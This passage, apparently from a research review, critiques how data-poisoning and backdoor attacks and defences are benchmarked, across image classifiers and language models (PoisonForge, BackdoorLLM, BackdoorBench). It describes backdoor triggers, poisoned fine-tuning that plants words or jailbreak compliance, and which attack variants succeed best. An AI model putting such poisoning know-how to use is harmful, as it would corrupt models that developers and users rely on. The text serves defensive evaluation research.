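A model that has memorised its poisoned examples will repeat the behaviour when it sees them again, so testing on those examples shows little about how it behaves on new inputs. A backdoor that works only on prompts similar to the training data is a much smaller threat. Hughes and colleagues test their safety backdoors on such prompts and on three collections that they did not use for training or for choosing models.

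Pre-training and fine-tuning data should also be separate. In three of the four image attacks, the original researchers took both from the same dataset. This corresponds to an attacker who can alter a dataset only for the last stretch of training, which would be an odd kind of access. Schwarzschild and colleagues instead pre-trained on one dataset and fine-tuned on another. When they changed only this, all but one of the attacks got weaker.

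Detectors raise the same problem. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common mistakes. Data snooping, which means using information that would not be available in practice, was at least partly present in 73% of them. Keeping training and test files separate doesn't always prevent it. Kumar and Sahaym trained their own detector on half of their templates for planted documents and tested it on the other half. Both halves contained a copy of the question under attack, so the detector could do well on unseen templates by looking for that copy.

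### Construction cues

A construction cue is a feature that poisoned items share only because of how the benchmark's designers made them. In one of several examples from other branches of security, Arp and colleagues trained two malware detectors on 10,000 harmless Android apps from Google's store and 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese stores. One detector caught 96.4% of the malware. When the malware also came from Google's store, it caught 84.6%. Google's store address had been among the five most useful features for recognising a harmless app, so the detector was partly learning where an app came from. Its accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because most of the apps were harmless in both tests.

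Another example is programs that identify a programmer from their code. The test files came from a contest whose entrants pasted the same personal template into every answer, including parts they never used. When Arp and colleagues deleted the unused code from the test files, the accuracy of two published methods dropped by 48%. After they retrained the methods without the unused code, accuracy was only 6% to 7% below the original. The methods could therefore mostly do the task without the unused code, but nobody could have known this from the original score.

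Testing a very simple detector is an easy way to expose a cue that gives the attack away. On one dataset of network attacks, Arp and colleagues compared a complex neural detector with a rule that looked only at the number of packets in each ten-second window. The rule's AUROC was 0.998 and the neural detector's was 0.968. The simulated attack sent so many packets that counting them was enough to detect it, so the dataset could not show whether the neural detector was worth using.

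### One copied question

*Ranking Is Not Deciding*, an October 2026 preprint by Kumar and Sahaym, seems to be the most detailed study of construction cues in poisoning tests. It covers documents that a chatbot fetches, not training data, so its numbers don't measure training-data security.

Kumar and Sahaym checked 21 published evaluations of defences against planted documents that copy the question under attack. In eight, they could verify that the planted documents contained the question. In five, the planted documents had a different cue, either repeated text or an unusual length. In one of these, the planted documents ran to 119–162 words and every clean one was exactly 100 words long, so word count alone separated the two with an AUROC of 0.999. Two evaluations used planted documents that did not copy the question, and the published material on the remaining six was not enough to tell.

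They propose two statistics that anyone can compute before running a defence. Containment is the share of planted documents that include the target question word for word, ignoring capitals and punctuation. Length overlap is the share of planted documents whose word count falls between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the clean documents. If those percentiles are 50 and 300 words, and 91 of 100 planted documents fall in that range, the overlap is 0.91. A containment of 1 or an overlap near 0 means that a trivial rule may find all the planted documents. In their medical test set, containment was 1.00 and overlap was 0.00, and a rule that used only word count caught every planted document with no false alarms.

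Their main experiment, in which they deleted only the copied question, used general-knowledge questions and the original attackers' own text.

| Filter | Missed with the question | Missed without it | False positives, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard, a published filter that Kumar and Sahaym re-implemented | 19.1% | 76.3% | 6.5%, 6.1% |
| TrustRAG's first stage, which looks for groups of similar documents | 0.0% | 7.0% | 14.9%, 15.3% |
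| Kumar and Sahaym's own detector | 1.5% | 11.8% | 1.0%, 1.4% |
| A rule that looks for the copied question | 0.0% | 88.2% | 2.5%, 2.3% |

RAGuard's AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758. Even with the threshold reset to allow 5% false positives, the share of planted documents it missed rose from 21.6% to 79.6%. A badly placed threshold therefore does not explain the drop, and the filter had lost much of its ability to tell planted documents from clean ones. The rule that simply searched for the question had also beaten RAGuard on the original test, at a lower false-positive rate.

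The filters that held up may have relied on other cues. TrustRAG's first stage looks for near-duplicates, and the attack plants five similar documents per question. Kumar and Sahaym's own detector benefited from the planted documents being short. When they edited real passages to carry the false claim and also matched the lengths, its AUROC fell to 0.518, close to chance.

Removing only one cue, on only one collection, can make a detector look robust when it isn't. On the medical documents, deleting the copied question raised their own detector's miss rate by about one percentage point, while matching the lengths raised it by 98. On the financial documents, deleting the question raised it by 42 points and matching the lengths by one.

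Changes made to the documents can also mislead. Kumar and Sahaym lengthened the short medical documents by adding ordinary sentences, and a filter that flags improbable text began to miss 36.1% of them. When they added the same sentences with the words shuffled, which kept the length and vocabulary but removed the meaning, the filter missed none. The fluent padding had made the documents look more natural, so the misses had little to do with length. Kumar and Sahaym withdrew the main result of an earlier draft, which relied on this filter.

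They also limit their other claims. They tested four document collections, with 40 questions for each evaluation, and most of the planted text came from their own generator. Their two statistics indicate roughly which collections will be too easy, but the prediction for a particular filter and attack was wrong in 40 of 90 cases. The collections had 21,000 to 34,000 documents, far fewer than is usual in this field. In a much larger collection, fewer planted documents without the copied question would reach the chatbot. A low-cue test set can still contain cues that nobody thought to measure.

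### Whether training-data benchmarks have the same problem

The same is true of poisoned training data, since researchers usually generate the poisoned items with one program and take the clean items from elsewhere. In *PoisonForge*, all ten poisoned examples in a run belong to the attacked task and none of the 1,000 clean examples do. If that task is writing poems, a filter that deleted every request for a poem would score 100% recall with no false positives. This doesn't affect Sun and colleagues' own results, but anyone who uses their data to test a filter should first add clean examples of the attacked task.

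No one seems to have run Kumar and Sahaym's full procedure on poisoned training data. The closest measurement may be in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, where a filter for improbable text ranked clean inputs as more suspicious than poisoned ones. On a set of tweets, the median perplexity was 233 for clean inputs and 59 for poisoned ones. The researchers also ranked items by the model's error on the answers after two passes of poisoned training. On two of the three tasks, the AUROC was 0.000, meaning that practically every poisoned answer had a lower error than every clean one, so a filter for unusually low error would have seemed perfect on those tasks.

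It is hard to know whether a feature shared by poisoned examples is a real mark of poison or a construction cue, meaning a byproduct of how researchers built the data. A low error after training could be a real mark, because attackers need the model to learn their examples quickly and consistent examples are easy to learn. Low perplexity in the inputs seems more likely to reflect how the researchers wrote them. Some shared features are necessary to the attack. For example, a backdoor needs its trigger to recur in the data, so a filter that finds the recurring trigger is detecting the attack itself.

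To find out, researchers can remove the feature and check whether the attack still works. This takes little compute for a chatbot's documents, because they only have to check that the search system still finds the edited document. For training data, they have to train a new victim model on the edited poison. If the ASR stays high and the filter's recall falls sharply, the filter depended on a cue that an attacker could drop. If the ASR also falls sharply, the feature was part of the attack and the filter's original recall was a valid result.

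Testing the original poison and four edited versions, with three seeds each, would be practical for fine-tuning. Each of Sun and colleagues' usual runs took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, so the 15 runs needed for one model and one attack would take about seven and a half hours. The same test would take far more computing for models pre-trained from scratch.

Research on detecting whether a text was in a model's training data offers a check that takes less work. A test that never looks at the model should do no better than chance at this task. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) found that such "blind" tests beat chance on existing evaluation sets, because the texts inside and outside the training data differed in other ways, such as their dates. Even when the two groups matched on average, a blind test could sometimes still identify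 unusual texts. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) applies the idea to models trained on tables of data. It runs the same audit on a second model that never trained on any of the datasets in question, and counts only accuracy above the audit's accuracy on that model as evidence.

For a poisoning benchmark, the equivalent would be a set of decoys that the designers make with the same generator, for the same tasks and at the same lengths as the poisoned items, but that contain nothing harmful. Suppose a filter flags 90% of the poisoned items, 80% of the decoys and 5% of the ordinary clean data. The usual report would give 90% recall at a 5% false positive rate. The decoys would show that the filter was mostly recognising the generator's style.

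## Training the victim models under one protocol

The score depends heavily on how researchers train the victim models on the poisoned data. The kind of network, the training algorithm, the image preparation and the number of repeat runs all matter. The benchmark that Schwarzschild and colleagues presented in 2021 still demonstrates this very clearly, although it covers only image classifiers and all its attacks are more than five years old.

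### Changing one condition at a time

Schwarzschild and colleagues rebuilt four attacks. Two of them, Feature Collision and Convex Polytope, are triggerless, and each is meant to make a model misclassify one particular image. The other two, Clean Label Backdoor and Hidden Trigger Backdoor, are meant to make it misclassify any image that carries a small patch. The researchers started from the original settings, changed one condition at a time, and ran 100 trials of each version.

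| Attack | Original conditions | Ordinary training recipe | ResNet-18 as the victim | Network the attacker has not seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | 92% | 51% | 4% | 4% |
| Convex Polytope | 88% | 19% or 12% | 88% (already used) | 16% |
| Clean Label Backdoor | 86% | 1% | 80% | 86% (already unseen) |
| Hidden Trigger Backdoor | 69% | 11% | 18% | 2% |

For the ordinary recipe, the researchers rescaled the pixel values, trained on randomly cropped and mirrored copies of the images (data augmentation), and used stochastic gradient descent, the usual training algorithm for such networks. The original tests of Feature Collision and Convex Polytope used a different algorithm, Adam. ResNet-18 is a widely used image classifier, while the original Feature Collision test used a variant of AlexNet that few developers would choose.

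Schwarzschild and colleagues report two success rates for Convex Polytope, 19.09% in the main text and 12% in an appendix, both far below 88%. No whole number of successes in 100 trials gives 19.09%, so the two figures probably come from different runs.

They conclude that models trained with stochastic gradient descent are much harder to poison, but their results support this only for Convex Polytope. When they prepared the images in the ordinary way and kept Adam, Feature Collision succeeded 42% of the time and Convex Polytope 37%. Switching from Adam to stochastic gradient descent then cut Convex Polytope to 12% but raised Feature Collision to 51%, an increase that could be due to chance. The drop in Feature Collision's success rate therefore came entirely from how the images were prepared.

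Developers have good reason to use the usual rescaling and augmentation even if they aren't worried about poisoning. On the benchmark's standard image collection, the two steps raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 87% to 95%. An attack that works only without them is effective against models that few people would deploy.

### The rules of the benchmark

The main image collection is CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. In the transfer-learning test, the researchers freeze a network they have already trained on a different collection and train only a new final layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images. The attacker may alter 25 of these. In the other test, they train a whole network from scratch on all 50,000 images, of which the attacker may alter 500. Both tests use the pixel limit of 8 and the seeded targets. Each reported rate comes from 100 trials, except in one test with 25.

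Both budgets are 1% of the data, but the altered images all come from a single class, so the attacker controls 10% of that class. To judge whether this is realistic, the researchers searched Google Images for each of the ten class names and counted how many of the first 100 results came from the same source. The largest source supplied 5 to 14 images, depending on the class. The researchers therefore regard 10% of a class as a large budget for an attacker on the open web.

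The attacker always has a copy of one network. In a white-box test, the victim uses that same frozen network. In a black-box test, the victim uses one of two other kinds of network, and the benchmark averages the results. In the from-scratch test, the victim starts from random weights, so the attacker never has the victim's final weights.

The researchers ran the same tests on TinyImageNet, a collection of small images in 200 classes, and added two newer triggerless attacks, Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew. All figures are success rates in percent.

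| Attack | CIFAR-10 white-box | CIFAR-10 black-box | CIFAR-10 from scratch | TinyImageNet white-box | TinyImageNet black-box | TinyImageNet from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | 22 | 7.0 | 1.3 | 49 | 2.0 | 4 |
| Convex Polytope | 33 | 7.0 | 0.7 | 14 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 | 100 | 10.5 | 44 |
| Witches' Brew | not run | not run | 26 | not run | not run | 32 |
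| Clean Label Backdoor | 5 | 6.5 | 1.0 | 3 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Hidden Trigger Backdoor | 10 | 9.5 | 2.7 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |

Bullseye Polytope succeeds 85% of the time when the attacker has the victim's network and 8.5% of the time when the victim uses one unfamiliar to the attacker. The 85% is the relevant figure for a developer who builds on a popular public network, because the attacker can download that network too. For a developer who trains from scratch on data like CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew is the greater danger. Its 26% success rate is an average over three kinds of network: 45% for the kind the attacker had, and 25% and 8% for the other two.

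### Rankings that change with the setting

Convex Polytope beat Feature Collision by 33% to 22% on CIFAR-10 but lost by 14% to 49% on TinyImageNet. The order also reversed on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could alter 250 of the 2,500 images instead of 25, with Feature Collision reaching 93% and Convex Polytope 49%.

The black-box rates are low partly because the attacker prepared the poison on only one network. With 250 poisoned images, Feature Collision's black-box rate rose from 17% to 69% when the attacker prepared the images on several kinds of network. So the 7–10% in the main table is not the most that an attacker without the victim's network could achieve.

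In another experiment, Schwarzschild and colleagues held the poisoned share at 1% and increased the training set from 500 images to 50,000, so the number of poisoned images rose from 5 to 500. They ran each attack under its original conditions. Convex Polytope's success rate fell from 100% to 26%. Clean Label Backdoor's stayed at or below 10% until there were 200 poisoned images, then climbed to 92%. Researchers testing on 500 images and on 50,000 would therefore rank the two attacks in opposite orders, although both would report a 1% budget.

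Repeating this experiment under the benchmark's own transfer-learning rules changed the results again. Clean Label Backdoor's success rate never exceeded 5%. Convex Polytope's rose from 19% at 5 poisoned images to 33% at 25, then dropped to 4% at 500. The effect of adding data on a single attack therefore depends on the training recipe.

### What 100 trials can show

Every trial of a triggerless attack ends in a success or a failure, because there is only one target image. Witches' Brew succeeded against ResNet-18 in 45 of 100 trials, so its standard error is

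$$\sqrt{\frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{100}} \approx 0.05,$$

or about 5 percentage points. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 55%.

The black-box rates combine the results on two victim networks, so each comes from 200 trials. The standard error is 1.8 points for Feature Collision's 7.0% and 2.0 points for Bullseye Polytope's 8.5%. The difference between the two rates is 1.5 points, with a standard error of about 2.7 points, so it doesn't show which attack is stronger. It would take about 2,500 trials per attack to make a difference of that size twice its standard error. All five black-box rates on CIFAR-10 are between 6.5% and 9.5%, which is too close together to rank the attacks usefully.

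The reversal between Feature Collision and Convex Polytope is better supported, but not fully. Feature Collision's 35-point lead on TinyImageNet is almost six times its standard error, while Convex Polytope's 11-point lead on CIFAR-10 is only 1.8 times its standard error. For models trained from scratch on TinyImageNet, the researchers ran only 25 trials to save computing power. Bullseye Polytope scored 44% and Witches' Brew 32%, but the standard error of that 12-point gap is nearly 14 points.

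By the same arithmetic, the paper gives only modest evidence for its complaint that hand-picked pairs of classes distorted the original results. Drawing the pairs at random raised the success rate from 80% to 92% for Feature Collision, about 2.5 standard errors, and from 83% to 88% for Convex Polytope, about one standard error.

The usual standard error formula is unreliable for success rates near zero. For an attack that never succeeds in the trials, it gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies certainty that the attack can't work. When there were fewer than five successes or failures, the researchers substituted the largest possible standard error, which is 5 percentage points for 100 trials. This is very cautious, because zero successes in 100 trials is fairly good evidence that the true rate is below 3%. If the rate were 3%, the chance of seeing no successes would be $0.97^{100}$,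 or about 5%.

Fixed targets also allow a more sensitive comparison than the published totals. Suppose attack A succeeds on 45 of the 100 targets and attack B on 33. If the two rates are treated as separate samples, the 12-point gap between them has a standard error of about 7 points. But suppose B succeeded only on targets where A did too. Then the attacks differed on 12 targets, and A succeeded on all 12. If the attacks were equally strong, a result this one-sided would happen by chance about once in 2,000 times. This comparison requires each attack's result on every target.

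Some of the benchmark's published figures are inconsistent. An appendix gives lower white-box rates on CIFAR-10 than the rest of the paper for four of the five attacks, such as 24% instead of 33% for Convex Polytope. Most of these gaps are small enough to come from two separate runs. Hidden Trigger Backdoor's from-scratch average appears as 2.67%, but the three rates behind it (0%, 4% and 1%) average 1.67%. The public leaderboard that Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues maintain lists Feature Collision's black-box rate on TinyImageNet as 32.0%, while the paper gives 2.0% in two places. The leaderboard figure is probably a typing error, but it makes Feature Collision look like the strongest black-box attack on that dataset.

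The leaderboard lists only the paper's six attacks. Anyone who wants to add another must post all 100 batches of poisoned images online so that others can check the score. This rule is sensible, but it may have discouraged some people from submitting attacks.

### A grid of attacks against defences

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, tested attacks and defences together. They implemented 20 backdoor attacks and 32 defences in shared code and ran 12 of the attacks against 16 of the defences. They repeated this at five poison budgets from 0.1% to 10%, on four image collections and four kinds of network. The full grid would have

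$$12 \times 16 \times 5 \times 4 \times 4 = 15{,}360$$

combinations, of which they ran 11,492, or about three quarters. They also published the models, so other researchers can test a new defence on the same victims.

They summarize each pairing with a defence effectiveness rate:

$$\mathrm{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_{\mathrm{ASR}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\mathrm{acc}}) + 1}{2}$$

Here $\Delta_{\mathrm{ASR}}$ is how far the defence lowers the ASR, and $\Delta_{\mathrm{acc}}$ is how far it lowers accuracy on clean images. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. A defence that cuts the ASR from 100% to 0% but also cuts accuracy from 94% to 10% scores $(1 - 0.84 + 1)/2 = 0.58$, so the measure ranks a defence that ruins the model above one that does nothing. Anyone using the leaderboard should look at accuracy and ASR separately.

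Poisoning more of the training data can make an attack easier to stop. Against several defences that fine-tune the poisoned model on a small set of clean images, the ASR first rose with the budget and then fell sharply. Wu and colleagues tested an attack with correctly labelled images at budgets of 5% and 10%. At 5%, the victim already classified 99% of the clean fine-tuning images correctly, so fine-tuning barely changed it. At 10%, it classified only 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed it enough to weaken the backdoor. Another defence isolates the 500 images it rates most suspicious. None of the 500 were poisoned at 5%, and all of them were at 10%. A benchmark that tested only the 10% budget would make both kinds of defence look much more effective than they are.

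Filters showed the opposite pattern in most cases, because more poisoned images got past them as the budget grew. Most defences did much worse on TinyImageNet than on the three datasets of smaller or simpler images. Most methods, especially defences that remove parts of the network, were also sensitive to a few of their settings. A ranking of defences at their default settings could therefore partly reflect which defaults suit CIFAR-10.

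Wu and colleagues chose methods that were easy to implement and reproduce, and that were either classics or recent publications at leading venues. They left out methods with too many settings or with results that varied randomly between runs. These criteria are reasonable for shared software, but they probably make the field look more stable than it is. An attacker has no reason to avoid a method because it is hard to reproduce.

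The selection also mixes different kinds of attacker. At least seven of the 20 attacks require control of the training process, which goes beyond data poisoning, so a defence's average over all the attacks does not measure how well it works against someone who can only plant data. The benchmark has no triggerless attacks and no language models, and its largest dataset has 100,000 small images. One of the four kinds of network classified only 45% of TinyImageNet correctly even without poison, so a developer would probably not have deployed it.

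Wu and colleagues mention that attack results often fluctuate widely when they repeat a test with a different random choice of images to poison. The public leaderboard nevertheless has only one training run per combination. Each ASR is measured on thousands of images, and with 9,000 of them the standard error of a 50% rate is only half a point. But those images all go through the same model, so they amount to one trial, and the standard error leaves out the variation between trained models.

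*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* has the same weakness on a smaller scale, with one fixed seed and no error bars. In one test, a classifier's accuracy rose from 94.75% to 94.80% after poisoning, a difference of one image in a test set of 2,000.

### A learning rate that never fell

Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, found that a single training setting had distorted part of the BackdoorBench leaderboard. Developers of image classifiers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which improves accuracy. For three of the sixteen attacks the study audited, BackdoorBench scheduled the first reduction after 100 passes through the data but also ended training after 100 passes, so the rate never fell. The attacks' creators had trained for 600 to 1,000 passes, and BackdoorBench shortened the runs without changing the schedule. Its first paper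 did list the schedule for two of the three attacks.

These victims therefore started with poor accuracy. Fine-tuning them as a defence often improved it, so the defence appeared to remove the backdoor and make the model better. Xu and colleagues checked this with matched controls that were nearly clean. Each control had up to ten poisoned images, because the software does not run with none, and the researchers kept only controls with an ASR below 5%. They trained the controls for two attacks, WaNet and BadNets, with both timetables and eleven seeds each, then applied three defences and averaged the change in accuracy.

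| Training settings | Learning rate | Accuracy before defence | Average change after defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet, as published | Never falls | 91.50% | 1.84 points higher |
| WaNet, corrected | Falls gradually | 94.18% | 0.78 points lower |
| BadNets, as published | Falls gradually | 93.71% | 0.50 points lower |
| BadNets, altered | Never falls | 91.09% | 2.08 points higher |

The sign of the change followed the learning rate in all 44 runs, whichever attack the settings came from. This is strong evidence that the apparent benefit came from finishing an undertrained model rather than from removing a backdoor. After the correction, the backdoor also took hold in the poisoned WaNet models for all eleven seeds instead of eight. The neglected setting had therefore made the attack look weaker and the defences look less damaging to the models.

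The defence effectiveness rate hid the problem because it counts any gain in accuracy as zero. Xu and colleagues read 48 papers that propose defences and cite BackdoorBench. In two of them, the claim that the defence did not reduce accuracy depended on the undertrained victim models. Thirteen of the 48 had reused the benchmark's models. Reusing shared models saves work, but it also spreads any mistake in them to many papers.

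The mistake doesn't much affect comparisons between defences against the same attack, because they all start from the same victim. It matters when someone compares a defence with no defence, or averages over attacks. The study is a preprint, one person coded the 48 papers, and all its new experiments used small images, so the size of the effect may well differ elsewhere.

### Newer benchmarks

No single benchmark seems to have replaced these two, and researchers still build on both. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, made the broadest recent comparison of backdoor defences. They reviewed 183 papers and found that over 73% of the defences had been tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, an old collection of handwritten digits. They then tested about 15 defences against five attacks on datasets including ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million images in 1,000 classes.

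The ranking of defences again changed with the dataset. On ImageNet-1K, only the Metasift filter kept the ASR at or below 1% while preserving accuracy of roughly 66–80%. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, models trained after Metasift filtering averaged 12.6% accuracy even without poison. Two other defences, NAD and PDB, did best on CIFAR-100, but on ImageNet-1K NAD severely reduced the model's accuracy and PDB did not finish within ten hours. Abad and colleagues used every defence's default settings and acknowledge that this probably understates how well some of them work.

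They also repeated one combination ten times, with a poison budget of 0.5%. Accuracy on clean images stayed stable for most defences, but the ASR fluctuated widely for more than half of them. They recommend repeating every evaluation and reporting the spread, but they repeated only this combination. Their 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing, so ten repeats of everything would have taken more than four and a half years on the same hardware. A smaller grid with repeats would probably be more useful to a developer choosing between two defences, while a broad grid is better for finding where a defence fails.

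The 2021 benchmark is now used mainly as a source of attacks for new tests. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, ran gradient matching, the method behind Witches' Brew, on 100 aeroplane images. They aimed each image at all nine other classes and trained eight models for each of the 900 combinations. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the combinations succeeded every time and 17% succeeded less than 40% of the time, so the average doesn't show how the attack performs on the hardest targets. The same method scored 45% in the 2021 benchmark, also on ResNet-18 with a 1% budget. The benchmark's victim models trained for 200 passes instead of 40 and its targets came from random classes, so the gap can't be attributed to the attack.

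Other recent benchmarks cover settings that the older two leave out. *BackFed* (2025) standardizes tests of backdoors in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. It covers image and language models, and its tests exposed failures in leading defences when participation was realistic. For poisoned fine-tuning data, *PoisonForge* comes closest to a common protocol for attacks on language models, and Hughes and colleagues' collection of backdoored models comes closest to one for detection.

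## Measuring the damage in language models

Researchers can measure an attack on an image classifier by counting how often the classifier outputs the attacker's label. A language model outputs free text, so researchers need a rule for deciding which texts count as a success for the attacker. The rule can be a text search, a trained classifier or a second language model acting as judge.

### Scoring free text

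Sun and colleagues search each output for the planted words, matching only whole words. Anyone can repeat the search and get the same result, but it misses variants such as "Guatemalan" for "Guatemala", so the true success rate may be somewhat higher than the reported one. Matching parts of words can instead make the reported rate too high. In one attack that Hughes and colleagues test, the attacker wants the model to label harmful requests "safe" instead of "unsafe". Searching for "safe" within words would match both labels and count every output as a success.

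A text search also can't determine what an answer means. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) poisoned preference data to make models mention a chosen company or political topic. When the trigger was present, their poisoned version of Meta's open model Llama-3-8B mentioned Donald Trump in 86% of its answers. A sentiment classifier rated 36% of the answers that mentioned him as positive, 48% as neutral and 17% as negative. An attacker who wanted favourable mentions would therefore have succeeded in about 31% of answers.

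Some attackers want to make a model behave in a certain way, such as complying with harmful requests. Researchers can measure compliance by counting every answer that lacks a stock refusal phrase, but this also counts confused or useless answers. Hughes and colleagues also run a classifier, a model trained to decide whether an answer does what the harmful request asked. It can recognise harmful answers in many wordings, but it will probably be less reliable on answers unlike those it was trained on.

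For attacks on tone, Hughes and colleagues use a small language model as a judge of whether each answer is strongly negative. When the target is a public figure, the judge can also mark an answer as not discussing that person, and the researchers exclude those answers from the success rate. If 80 of 200 answers discuss the person and 60 of those are negative, the success rate is 75%. Dividing by all 200 answers would give 30%, which is the share of all answers that discuss the person negatively.

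Fu and colleagues score another of their attacks with a reward model, which gives each answer numerical ratings for helpfulness, honesty and other qualities. They define attack success as the drop in the average rating. Their score of 48 for Llama-3-8B's helpfulness means that the average rating fell from about 64 to about 16, so it isn't comparable to an ASR of 48%.

Researchers can also measure damage by checking which of two given answers the model assigns a higher probability, instead of having it write its own. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* does this after training models on poisoned preference data. The models learned to prefer the planted answers, but this preference carried over only partly to the answers they wrote for new prompts, so a score based on probabilities alone would have overstated the damage.

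Classifiers and judges make mistakes in both directions. If $p$ is the true success rate, $s$ the share of real successes that the judge recognises and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts, the measured rate is

$$m = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

Suppose the judge flags 90% of the answers that do what the attacker wants ($s = 0.9$) and 10% of those that don't ($f = 0.1$). A clean model that does what the attacker wants 2% of the time gets a measured rate of 11.6%, mostly because of false alarms. A poisoned model with a true rate of 80% gets 74%. Subtracting the clean model's rate removes the baseline that false alarms add to both rates, but the measured gap is still 62.4 points, while the true gap is 78. This calculation assumes that the judge has the same error rates on both models' answers. Poisoned answers may differ in style from clean ones, so researchers should check a sample from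 each model by hand.

### What the model did before the attack

*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared five data-poisoning attacks on several models. One of the attackers' goals was jailbreaking, or getting a model to answer harmful requests that it should refuse. The poisoned rates below are averages over the five attacks.

| Model | Original model, trigger added | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, trigger added |
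|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 83.2% | 57.6% | 88.9% |
| Llama-2-13B | 15.8% | 10.3% | 89.8% |

The attack added 74 points for Llama-2-13B but only about 6 for Mistral-7B, because Mistral-7B already complied with most harmful requests before the attack. The last column doesn't show this difference, so the two models look equally vulnerable there.

The choice of baseline also matters for Mistral-7B. Without the trigger, the poisoned model complied less often than the original model, probably because the fine-tuning data included refusals. Adding the trigger raised the poisoned model's compliance by 31 points. Neither baseline is a matched clean control, because the original model never went through the fine-tuning and the other baseline is the poisoned model itself.

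An attack success rate (ASR) of 100% can mean almost nothing if the model can no longer do its normal task. *ELBA-Bench* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven fine-tuning attacks on a task that sorts text messages into two classes. On Llama-2-13B, four of the attacks reached 100% ASR, but accuracy on clean messages was between 50% and 58%. If half of the test messages belong to each class, a model that gives every message the attacker's label would have 100% ASR and 50% clean accuracy, and these models may have learned little more than that. Another attack reached 100% ASR with 93% clean accuracy, which is much better evidence of a working backdoor. The paper's text describes one attack as keeping about 95% clean accuracy on every classification dataset with Llama-2-7B, but its results show 54.75% for that attack on the text messages.

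A backdoor can also respond to inputs that only resemble the trigger. Liu and colleagues call the rate at which this happens the false trigger rate. One attack on Llama-2-7B, tested on tweet classification, had an attack success rate of 100%, a clean accuracy of 92.5% and a false trigger rate of 99%. Almost any imitation of the trigger activated the backdoor, so users could set it off by accident and a tester could find it without guessing the exact phrase.

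A backdoor can be more dangerous when it responds to triggers that never appeared in training. Fu and colleagues put year labels in their training prompts, with poisoned answers for 2024 and 2025 and normal answers for 2022 and 2023. On prompts labelled 2026, which were not in the training data, Llama-3-8B's helpfulness rating was 28, about the same as for the poisoned years and far below the 63 for the clean years. A test that used only the trained labels would not have shown that the backdoor extended to 2026.

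### The mean and the maximum

*PoisonForge* reports most of these quantities together. Sun and colleagues ran all 16 versions of their attack on 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, always with 10 poisoned examples among 1,000 clean ones.

The average attack success rate (ASR) over all models and versions was 38.8%. The ASR of each model's most vulnerable version averaged about 80% and passed 70% for all 12 models except Mistral-7B.

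The mean across versions applies to an attacker who picks a version at random, which no sensible attacker would do. The maximum applies to an attacker who knows in advance which version works best on the victim's model. It also tends to be too high, because the best of several noisy results is partly due to luck. If four versions all have a true rate of 60% and the measurements have a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest measured rate will average about 70%.

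In this case, luck explains little of the gap. Sun and colleagues also average each version over the 12 models:

| Planted word, mentioned five times per example | One fixed word | Any word in the category |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 64.5% | 77.9% |
| Person's name | 50.4% | 12.7% |
| Average of all four kinds of word | 57.7% | 50.4% |

An attacker who always chose the category of years would average 77.9% without testing the victim, almost as much as the maximum, which assumes the attacker knows the best version for every model. But a real attacker presumably has a particular word in mind and can't switch to years just because they are easier to plant. For someone who wants to promote one named person, the relevant figure is 50.4%.

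The category results also depend on whether the model learns a general rule. The ten poisoned poems contained seven different years, yet the fine-tuned models used an average of 39 of the 56 years on the list. With names, they mostly repeated the two or three singers in the poisoned poems. A text search for the exact planted words would have missed most of the years.

All of these averages are for writing poems. The mean was 22.0% for expanding an event summary into a story and 12.3% for writing a story around given facts. The average across the three tasks is about 24%. Sun and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how much freedom each task leaves, since a poem's title constrains the text far less than a list of facts does.

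The paper does not report how often an unpoisoned model produces the planted words on the attacked tasks. Before fine-tuning, the models never used these words on the unrelated tasks, but that doesn't show how often an ordinary poem or life story mentions a year. The baseline is probably small for one fixed name and larger for any year between 1970 and 2025. It is worth checking because, in the task that expands an event into a story, the attack reached 82.3% with the category of years and 23.2% with a single fixed year, and some of the stories counted in the 82.3% might have mentioned a year anyway.

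The training method mattered even more than the choice of version. The main results use LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. When the researchers fine-tuned all the weights of three models, the mean ASR was 4.7%, compared with 43.1% for LoRA. They attribute the gap to the poison's influence being spread over more weights, but they also used a learning rate ten times lower for full fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues had found that an attacker needs more poisoned examples at low learning rates, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the training method and how much from the learning rate. The 4.7% may not hold for developers who fine-tune all the weights at the higher rate.

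### Why ordinary test scores missed it

The mean spillover rate was 0.47%, or between two and three of the 500 unrelated answers. At that rate, someone reading a few dozen unrelated answers would probably see no spillover. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B averaged over 1.3%, and the worst single case was 6.6%.

Across the 36 combinations of model and standard test, the poisoned model's score differed from the original's by an average of 1.0 percentage point and never by more than 3.4. The poisoned model scored higher in 16 of the 36 cases.

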